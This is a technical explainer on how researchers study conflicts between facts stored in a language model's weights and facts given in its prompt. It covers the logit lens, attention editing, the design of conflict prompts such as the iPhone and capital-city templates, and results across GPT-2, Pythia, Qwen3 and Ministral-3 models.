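# Tracing conflicts between a language model's stored facts and retrieved facts with the logit lens and attention editing

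## What the two tools do and where the two facts come from

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can answer a factual question from its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs, or from text in its prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when these two sources disagree. They gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model completes the second sentence with Apple when the first is missing. Adding the first sentence makes Google a candidate too, and the model can output only one of them next.

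A parametric fact is a fact the model can output without help from the prompt, because training stored it in the weights. This definition doesn't require the model to believe anything. A retrieved fact, or context fact, is one that appears in the prompt, whether an experimenter wrote it there or a search system fetched it. Apple is the memorised answer and Google is the context answer. Ortu and colleagues call them the factual and the counterfactual token, which fits their prompts, where the context is always wrong.

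Outside experiments, the context is often right. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data has an outdated fact in its weights, and a sentence about the final in the context supplies the current one. One would usually want the model to follow the context in such a case, but not if the sentence came from a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to mislead the model.

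*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), calls a contradiction between the prompt and the weights a context-memory conflict. These conflicts arise when the world changes after training, as in the football case, or when somebody puts false information into the documents or the conversation, as the attacker does. Fetching a newer document doesn't remove the conflict, because the old fact stays in the weights. Rewriting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make the stored facts inconsistent with each other.

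That last condition is called intra-memory conflict. It typically shows up when a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently, and Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to inconsistent training data. Inter-context conflict is a disagreement between parts of the prompt, such as when one retrieved article credits Google with the iPhone and another credits Samsung. A search system can easily produce several of these conflicts at once. Most of the research concerns context-memory conflict, though. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, and points out that a context-memory conflict gives experimenters some control because they can change the prompt.

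A prompt creates a context-memory conflict only if the model has stored a fact that the prompt contradicts. If a small model never stored who developed the iPhone, the sentence about Google creates no conflict.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this research are transformers, and only a few of their parts matter here. The description below mostly follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

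The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). It looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. The text then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each block computes a vector and adds it to the stream:

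x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the residual-stream vector after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention block, and m_l is the output of its MLP block. The stream is only a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head has an attention pattern, a table of weights A_ij for how much position i reads from position j. The head computes this table by comparing a "query" vector from the reading position with a "key" vector from every position it could read. A position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones, and its weights add up to one. The output of the head at position i is

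h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where W_V and W_O are matrices that training has fixed, and x_j is the stream at position j as it enters the layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, called normalisation, that comes first.) Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable halves. The pattern A settles which positions the head reads from, and the two matrices settle what it takes from them and how it writes the result. An experimenter can therefore change where a head reads without touching what it does with the material.

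The MLP block multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It has no access to other positions, so information can get from the word "Google" to the final "by" in the iPhone prompt only through attention.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix that yields one score per vocabulary token. The scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u), with z_t the logit of token t. For two particular tokens the total cancels out:

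P(Google) / P(Apple) = exp(z_Google − z_Apple)

The difference in the exponent is the logit gap, the logit of the context answer minus the logit of the memorised answer. At a gap of zero the two answers are equally likely, and at a gap of 2 the context answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the memorised one, whatever the logits of the other 50,000 tokens.

### Recall from the weights

A stored answer such as "Apple" has to get from the weights to the last position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a stored fact enters the computation in GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and compared three runs. The first was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which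 tends to spoil the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If this brings "Seattle" back, that vector matters for the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP blocks at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in the high layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

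*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the steps of factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is Apple. The main method was attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut that probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation first, and then the information about the subject that it needs for the answer.

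By the time that information moves, the subject's vector already encodes many associations with the subject. Geva and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary and found that close to half of its 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off consecutive early MLP blocks at the subject's position lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

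The remaining step is to pick one association out of many. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention block of at least one layer wrote a vector to the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. MLP blocks did this for 31.3%. The same answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than the transfer of a finished answer that Meng and colleagues had pictured. Some heads also store the fact in their own weights, which alone linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention wrote the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J.

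*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an example in GPT-2 small, where two heads move a country's name to the last position when the prompt asks for its capital. One of them, head 8 of layer 9, can also convert some countries into their capitals. The other, head 0 of layer 10, cannot, but it is active in many tasks, including ones where the answer comes entirely from the prompt. This makes it hard to sort a model's heads into one set for memory and another for context.

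The overall account of recall looks fairly solid for these models, but it comes from prompts that the models answered correctly and in which nothing contradicted the stored fact. The storage site is also less certain than the route. Meng and colleagues changed individual facts by rewriting a middle-layer MLP, but Geva and colleagues cite later work by Hase and colleagues in which edits elsewhere also changed facts. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

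### Copying from the prompt

Copying needs no stored fact about phones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. When token A appears again, the head attends to B, the token that followed A earlier, and raises B's logit. To count as an induction head in the paper's sense, a head must do both on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

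In the simplest case, copying takes two attention heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt, a previous-token head in a lower layer writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Google" carries the information that "by" preceded it. The prompt ends with "by" again. There, the induction head, in a higher layer, attends to the position whose preceding token was "by", which is "Google", and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Google". Because this works for any pair of tokens, a false sentence is as easy to copy as a true one, and the repeated wording in the prompt ("iPhone was developed by", twice) is close to ideal for this mechanism.

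The evidence that induction heads drive this sort of behaviour varies with the size of the model. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that removing the heads from small ones made them worse at using context. They call their evidence for large models with MLP blocks correlational. A follow-up, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), found that removing 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced what models gained from a few worked examples in the prompt. Blocking only the induction pattern in those heads did about as much harm as removing them, which is good evidence that the pattern is what the heads contribute.

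*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) distinguishes extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive ones such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the model has to produce Cairo. In the abstractive case, the model gets the task from the prompt and the fact from its weights, so the two sources complement each other. The iPhone prompt is an easy extractive case because it contains an exact pattern to repeat, which a retrieved article that worded the fact differently would lack. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also match similar tokens, not just identical ones, but this is the least supported part of their case.

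In a conflict prompt, both processes must write to the residual stream at the last position. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) had already used this to examine prompts that state a false capital for a country, and to study which attention heads push the model towards the false city and which towards the real one.

### Observing a run and intervening in it

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a residual-stream vector from an intermediate layer to score Google and Apple partway through the model's computation. An attention edit changes chosen entries of an attention pattern during a run, such as how much the final "by" attends to "Google", without changing the model's weights.

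The lens observes a run without changing it. It also doesn't require training a separate classifier on labelled examples, an advantage that *Lenses*, a course chapter on the method (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), emphasises. The lens shows that a token is decodable at some layer and position, but not whether the model goes on to use it. Suppose the lens ranks Apple above Google after layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and Google above Apple after layer 12. The readings would be the same whether the model was on course for Apple until a later head read "Google" from the prompt, or Apple's early lead was a by-product that no later layer used.

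An attention edit is an intervention, so it can test for dependence. If blocking attention from the last position to "Google" in the upper layers changes the answer to Apple, the original answer depended on that connection. The new answer does not show what information the connection carried, and the model never ran with such an edit in training. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the information may have passed through a layer the edit did not cover. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, so they blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

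Their study of recall shows why researchers want both kinds of evidence. They used knockout to find the layers in which the last position depends on the subject, and projection onto the vocabulary to show that what arrived there was often the answer itself. Ortu and colleagues applied the same combination to prompts in which memory and context conflict. They followed both answers through the layers of GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts, and used the lens to find the heads that widened or narrowed the gap between the answers. They then edited a few entries in those heads' attention patterns, which in GPT-2 small raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to about 50%.

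## Building prompts in which memory and context disagree

A conflict prompt makes a false statement, asks for the same fact and stops where the answer should come. Two templates recur in this research, and later teams have re-run the experiments on both. The first comes from Ortu and colleagues:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

The second comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*:

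> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

The iPhone prompt repeats its false sentence word for word up to the missing company, so induction heads can copy the company that followed the same words earlier. The capital prompt ends in "A:", which doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so copying "London" requires a looser match than repeated text.

Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset of almost 22,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues built for their work on editing facts. Each entry has a subject (iPhone), a relation (was developed by), the true answer and a plausible false one. Yu and colleagues used 248 countries and their capitals. They paired every country with every other country's capital and added a few alternative names, which gave 62,992 prompts.

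### Checking that the model knows the fact

Before adding the false statement, the experimenter gives the model the plain prompt ("iPhone was developed by") and keeps the fact only if the model answers correctly. This check must be repeated for each model, because different models store different facts. For models that also take images, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses a two-stage check in which the model must first name the person, building or artwork in a picture and then recall the fact about it. The paper recommends reporting the share of facts that survive, which indicates how strong the model's stored knowledge is.

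Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, asked models two yes/no questions about each fact. For example, a model had to deny that London is the capital of France and confirm that Paris is. This guards against models that tend to answer "no" to any question. The team excluded two of its 18 models because they answered both questions correctly for fewer than 10% of the facts.

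A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" because it stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. The paper examines the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which Meng and colleagues had based their account of recall on. The model could probably have answered 510 of them using such a shortcut, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have stored the fact.

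Saynova and colleagues use a stricter test. The answer has to appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The subject also has to be well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and neither its name nor the phrasing of the prompt may give the answer away. Only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL, and 601 for Llama 2 13B. These counts don't estimate how much the models know, because the researchers wanted a clean set and discarded doubtful cases. They also chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Still, their test would reject many facts that pass the plain check that most conflict studies use.

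### Choosing the false answer

The false answer should be of the same type as the true one, a company for a company or a city for a city. Within a type, the choice still affects the result. Ortu and colleagues sorted their prompts into ten groups by the similarity of the two answers, measured with word vectors from a separate model. The more similar the answers were, the more often the models gave the memorised one. In the most similar group, Pythia-6.9B did so in almost 45% of cases, compared with about 30% overall. Yu and colleagues found that models adopted a false capital more readily when it was rarely mentioned, like Palikir, than when it was often mentioned, like Beijing.

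The answer used as false must also be incorrect. Fouilhé and colleagues rebuilt the capitals dataset and dropped pairs in which the supposedly false city was another correct answer for the country. This left 47,299 prompts on 218 countries.

Ortu and colleagues required answers that fit in a single token. If the two answers were New York and New Delhi, both would begin with the token "New", and the logit gap at the position where the answer starts would be zero whatever the model was about to write. Single-token answers avoid this but exclude most longer names. The requirement also makes the dataset specific to one model's vocabulary, since a name that is one token for GPT-2 may be two for another model.

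### Scoring the answer

If both answers are single tokens, the experimenter can compare their probabilities at the end of the prompt. The context answer was more probable in 96% of Ortu and colleagues' prompts for GPT-2 small. This comparison always yields one of the two answers, even if the model would have written a third word.

The alternative is to let the model write and then search the text for either answer. Yu and colleagues had each model generate a full sentence, and counted "London" as a context answer and "Warsaw" as a memorised one. They report that models named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. But their figures for Pythia-1.4B on the full set are lower, with 26% context answers and 43% memorised answers, which leaves about 31% that were neither.

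What happens to that 31% can change the headline. Pythia-1.4B followed the context on 26% of all prompts, but on 38% of the prompts where it gave one of the two answers. Du and colleagues report the second kind of figure, which they call the context-following rate:

CFR = C / (C + M)

Here C is the number of context answers and M the number of memorised answers. CFR should be reported with the number of other answers, because two models can have the same CFR even if one gave a context or memorised answer to every prompt and the other to only a tenth of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) kept "neither" as a separate outcome, then repeated the analysis twice, counting these answers first as memorised and then as context answers, to check whether the conclusion held.

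Fouilhé and colleagues scored their prompts both by searching the first ten tokens of generated text and by comparing the log-probabilities of the two complete city names, which works for names of any length. Across models, the two methods agreed closely on the rate of memorised answers (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on the rate of context answers (about 0.73), mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the log-probability method cannot detect.

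### Faults in the iPhone-style prompts

Ortu and colleagues published their prompts, so Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues could rerun the knowledge check in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). Without the false sentence, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, while Pythia-6.9B did so on 9,137 of 10,000. Nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts therefore failed the filter that the original paper describes, and for some of them the model may have had no stored fact to conflict with the false statement.

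Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, also dropping prompts on which the model gave neither answer. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer on 304 of its prompts (4.98%), close to the 4% in the original study, so the faulty filter doesn't seem to have produced the main behavioural result.

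A second fault, which is harder to filter out, is that a model can produce the supposedly memorised answer to many of the prompts by copying it from the prompt. More than half of the prompts in the GPT-2 dataset were about cars and electronics. Practically all of these concern which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite", "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". Since the template states the subject twice, a prompt about the Nintendo DS Lite contains "Nintendo" twice and the false company once.

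The knowledge check can't detect this, because the plain prompt also contains the company's name. A test for overlap between subject and answer, like the one Saynova and colleagues used, would detect it. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on CounterFact, and the example they print has the same fault, because it is about who created the Apple A5 and the answer is Apple. The capital template has this fault for a few countries, such as Luxembourg, whose capital shares its name.

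Other collections of facts have fewer names of this kind but may be too hard for a small model. Dotsinski and colleagues tried MQuAKE, a dataset that leans towards arts, sport and law. GPT-2 small recalled only about 500 of its 8,346 facts. After the last filter, 228 prompts remained, too few for firm conclusions.

### Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence

Dotsinski and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small was mostly completing a repeated sentence and was little affected by the word "Redefine". To test this, they turned the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". A separate language model wrote the questions, and the team kept a prompt only if the model under test answered its question correctly without the false sentence.

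They also kept the original form of the prompt and replaced "Redefine" with five other openings. The table gives the share of memorised answers from GPT-2 small, with its attention unedited. All the percentages exclude answers that matched neither the memorised fact nor the one in the prompt.

| Opening of the prompt | Memorised answers |
|---|---|
| Review | 1.90% |
| Fact Check | 3.39% |
| Verify | 4.26% |
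| Redefine | 4.98% |
| Validate | 6.28% |
| Assess | 6.38% |
| Redefine, then a question | 49.8% |

The question raised the share about tenfold, to roughly the level that Ortu and colleagues had reached by editing attention. But the last row comes from a different set of 4,329 prompts, with its own filters and some added facts. So the 45-point gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, though filtering seems unlikely to explain most of it.

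The opening word has a much smaller effect, but "Assess" still produced more than three times as many memorised answers as "Review". Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" cast doubt on the sentence that follows, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often head articles that support a claim. "Verify" doesn't fit this explanation well, because it casts as much doubt as "Validate" but produced fewer memorised answers than "Redefine".

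An explicit instruction about which source to use has a far larger effect on recent models. Jeripity Venkata tested five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on questions such as who directed a film, with a sentence in the prompt naming the wrong person. The models gave the context answer nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, and still gave it in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time when it came alone, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation.

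The instruction also affects which answers should count as mistakes. The context answer is arguably correct after "Redefine", but it is an error after "use your own knowledge". Readers therefore need to know the instruction before they can learn much about a model's reliability from its rate of context answers.

The phrasing of a false statement also affects how persuasive it is. Du and colleagues phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. Averaged over 16 models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to an authority and sentences addressed to a small child were among the most persuasive, while reports of somebody else's belief and claims hedged with "might" were among the least. The capital template uses a bare assertion, so results from it may not carry over to other phrasings.

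### Frequency, size and training

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which facts a model keeps when the prompt contradicts them. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. They found that a model was more likely to give the memorised capital if its training text mentioned the country often. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested, gave more memorised answers overall. This increase appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries, then for rarer ones as models grew.

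Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or who founded a company. Larger models again tended to give memorised answers more often. The rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorised answers was 0.53 across all facts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The effect of frequency was less consistent. It met the team's criteria in 17 of the 31 models, and several others showed a weaker form of it. Training data for most of these models is private, so the team estimated frequency from general word counts. Two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed no effect. The smaller model is weak evidence because it gave memorised answers less than 3% of the time in every frequency group, which leaves little room for a trend. Its base version is stronger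 evidence because it gave memorised answers 21 to 32% of the time and also showed no trend.

Post-training turns base models, which have only learned to predict text, into assistants or trains them to reason at length. Its effect on conflicts differed between model families. Averaged over all the facts, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. Du and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally followed the context less than base models did. Qwen3-8B was a notable exception, which agrees with the direction that Fouilhé and colleagues found for Qwen3. Neither study supports a general rule that assistants follow the prompt more, or less, than base models do.

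### Filler, repetition and the wording of the question

The distance between the false statement and the question also changes the outcome. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the two, context answers in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. When they put the same prose before the false statement, leaving the statement right before the question, the figure was only 41%. A simple account of copying would predict the reverse, since the second arrangement puts the false city closer to the answer.

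This doesn't generalise. The same filler lowered context answers by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim was the only added text with a consistent effect. It raised context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

Repeating the false statement once brought every Pythia model to at least 85% context answers. Negating the statement affected small and large models differently. With "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160M chose the context city 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the plain statement, while Pythia-12B dropped from 51% to 9%. The smallest model evidently raises the score of any city the prompt mentions, regardless of what the prompt says about it, so a context answer from such a model is poor evidence that it processed the false claim.

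The wording of the final question had the largest effect. The study's abstract reports that phrasing alone can change reliance on memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points, while the body gives 95. The two numbers appear to describe different comparisons. The 80 matches a test of only the Pythia models, with and without filler, which measured how often they gave the answer from the context and found swings of 80 points or more. The 95 comes from a test of all 31 models without filler, which measured how often they gave the memorised answer. In that test, with the same false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time after the usual question and 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country).

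Together with the GPT-2 results, this also shows that no format favours the same source in every model. GPT-2 small gave many more memorised answers when the prompt asked a question instead of repeating the sentence. In Qwen3-14B, the question produced no memorised answers, while the continuation "The capital of Poland is", which repeats the wording of the false sentence exactly, produced 71%. The share of memorised answers in GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points across the five wordings, so a study limited to them would have missed how much the larger models' answers vary with wording.

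### When the fact was never stored

A model may give few memorised answers because it follows the context or because it never stored those answers. Suppose each prompt in a test names the wrong author for a book and then asks who wrote it. A model that has stored the right author for 10% of the books, and always gives the stored answer, will give the memorised answer for 10% of the books. So will a model that has stored every author but follows the prompt 90% of the time.

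Fouilhé and colleagues found that even when the prompt contained no conflicting context, no GPT-2 model and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters could name the author of any book in the test. Their near-zero rate of memorised authors under conflict therefore doesn't measure how they weigh context against memory. For capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters and above recalled at least 85% of the facts, so memory and context did compete there.

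The paper also reports that even the weak models preferred the right answer to a random alternative at least 50% of the time when the prompt mentioned neither. But guessing between two options would also give 50%, so this minimum alone is not evidence of a stored fact.

Missing facts also complicate the finding that larger models rely more on memory. Plain recall rose with size, from 13% in Pythia-160M to 53% in Pythia-12B, so larger models had more memorised answers to give. The correlation between size and memorised answers was about 0.8 for authors, founders and athletes' sports, but below 0.5 for capitals and languages, which most of the models knew. One would expect this pattern if part of the size effect came from larger models storing more facts, rather than being less likely to follow the prompt. Missing facts may also explain part of the frequency effect, because small models are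 least likely to have stored the capitals of rarely mentioned countries.

Counting only the facts that a model recalls when the prompt omits the false statement removes most of this ambiguity, provided the recall check uses the same wording as the conflict prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues did this when they switched to questions. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall with a plain continuation ("The capital of Poland is") and conflict with a question, and a model may recall a fact in only one of these formats.

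## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens

A blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. nostalgebraist applied the final normalisation and the unembedding of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, to vectors from its earlier layers, and found that the top-scoring tokens often made sense as guesses at the next word. For layer l, the formula is

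logits_l = W_U · norm(x_l)

Here W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the final normalisation. Each attention and MLP block also has a normalisation of its own, but training fitted W_U to the output of the final one, so the lens uses that one at every layer. (The original post left out part of it, a learned rescaling of each number in the vector.)

The early guesses in the post are mostly wrong but often reasonable. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess is "oreceptor", and the later guess is "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", the early guess is "million" and the final one is a comma, although the text continues with "billion". In later layers, the guesses approach the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct.

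Copied words could appear very late in the lens's output. One test text contained "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 XL correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist because the repetition is plain in the text. Induction heads, which researchers described later, partly explain the delay. Copying through them takes two heads in different layers, so the copied word can't appear immediately, but this doesn't explain a delay until the end of a 48-layer model.

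### Why intermediate vectors decode at all

The lens could easily have produced nonsense. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could compute the same outputs as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors in every layer. The rotated vectors would contain the same information, but the unembedding would not decode them into sensible tokens.

Transformers have little reason to do this, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If L is the last layer, then

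x_L = x_l + (a_(l+1) + m_(l+1)) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The intermediate vector x_l is therefore one term in the sum that the model finally decodes, and the lens shows what the model would output if all the layers after l added nothing. nostalgebraist also suggested that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, encourages a model to spread a computation over many layers in small changes. These are reasons to expect the lens to work, but they don't guarantee it, and it is least dependable in early layers.

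The logit lens reading at the last layer must match the model's output exactly, because no later layer adds anything. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, describes checking this for every prompt. The check takes little compute and catches coding errors such as applying the final normalisation twice.

### From a prompt to a curve

To use the lens on "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", an experimenter runs the prompt once and stores the residual-stream vector at every position after every layer. *Where Knowledge Collides* gets more detail by storing three vectors per layer: the layer's input, the stream after the attention block and the stream after the MLP block. The experimenter then decodes the vectors and records the scores for Google and Apple.

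The most important position is the final "by", where the model will produce its answer. The two occurrences of "iPhone" and the word "Google" are also worth decoding, but their readings mean something different because a transformer predicts the next token at every position. The prediction at "Google" is for the token after "Google", probably a full stop. A high score for Google or Apple at these positions suggests that the vector contains information related to that company, which later layers may or may not move to the final "by". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example with the Eiffel Tower in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets beginners use the lens. At the word "Tower", the layer 20 reading ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Both are related to the tower, but nothing at that position determines whether the prompt will be about its country or its city.

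Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the later mention of Google can't affect the first "iPhone" or the first "by". The logit lens readings at these two positions show what the model recalls before the conflict arises, which makes them a useful comparison within the same run.

The usual way to summarise the readings at the final "by" is to plot the logit gap by layer. Some papers plot the difference between log-probabilities instead. This is the same number, because the odds of Google against Apple are e raised to the power of the gap:

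log P(Google) − log P(Apple) = z_Google − z_Apple

Suppose the lens gave the following readings at the final "by" of a 12-layer model. These numbers are invented.

| Layer | Logit of Google | Logit of Apple | Logit gap | Odds of Google against Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 20 to 1 |

The final gap of 3 makes Google about 20 times as likely as Apple. Apple's logit rises throughout, from 0.9 to 12, but Apple becomes less likely relative to Google. The gap is more informative than either logit alone because adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

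The gap doesn't show how either answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary. If "the" had a logit of 12 in layer 8, it would be about 148 times as likely as Google, and the gap of 1 would be between two unlikely tokens. An answer's rank would show this, since Google could be second at best. Its probability would too, but changes in early layers are often hard to see in probabilities. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero for the first 22 of 28 layers in every condition, so the curves overlapped. The word's logit could have changed a good deal in those layers without visibly changing its probability.

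The lens can also compare all of a layer's probabilities with the final output. nostalgebraist used the Kullback-Leibler divergence for this, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence measures how close the model is to its final prediction, but the gap is a better measure of a conflict, because the divergence can also change when the probabilities of words unrelated to either company change.

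### Where GPT-2 small holds the two answers

Ortu and colleagues decoded both answers at every position and layer of GPT-2 small. In the early layers, the memorised answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the context answer scored highest at its own position in the prompt ("Google"). The first MLP block raised the memorised answer's average logit from 0.38 to 0.74 at the subject in the prompt's first sentence, and from 0.90 to 1.93 at the subject in the second.

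The finding about the subject agrees with the work on recall by Geva and colleagues, who found that early MLP blocks add associations to the subject's vector. The finding about "Google" is less informative. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into scores, so the starting vector at "Google" decodes to roughly "Google" before any layer has run. A high score there in the first layers is therefore expected even if the model makes no use of the word. The score's staying high in later layers is more informative. Ortu and colleagues report that the context answer ranked among the top 20 tokens in the first five layers and between 20th and 70th in the last part of the network. (The heading in their appendix assigns these ranks to the last position, but the caption and the numbers fit the position of the context answer.) These ranks are near the top of a vocabulary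 of about 50,000 tokens, so later heads could copy the word from that position.

The shared matrix also makes the logit lens harder to interpret at the subject. In a prompt about the Nintendo DS Lite, a vector that starts as the embedding of "Nintendo" will score well for "Nintendo" whether or not the model recalls who makes the console. The rise in that score across the first MLP block is somewhat better evidence of recall, though the block may partly have strengthened a name already present in the vector.

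At the final "by", the logits of the memorised and context tokens both began below 1 and reached about 15 in the last layer. The context token's logit became the higher of the two after about the fifth of the 12 layers, and the gap grew from there. Ortu and colleagues write that the memorised token is dominant in 96% of the examples, but they must mean the context token, because they begin the same sentence by saying that it usually has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

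These curves are averages over all 10,000 prompts, including the nearly half that failed the knowledge check when Dotsinski and colleagues reran it. The curve for the memorised answer therefore mixes real conflicts with cases where the model may have had little to recall. The gap might open later, or less widely, if the averages included only prompts about facts the model had stored.

### The same reading in 31 models

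Fouilhé and colleagues applied the lens to all 31 of their models, using the prompts about capitals. The prompts came in four versions, with a plain or a negated false statement and with or without 128 tokens of filler. For each version, they decoded the last position after every layer and averaged the gap over 500 prompts. In every model family, the gap opened decisively only in the second half of the network. In Ortu and colleagues' study, GPT-2 small's curves began to separate slightly before the halfway point. The two results are compatible because a gap can start small and become decisive several layers later.

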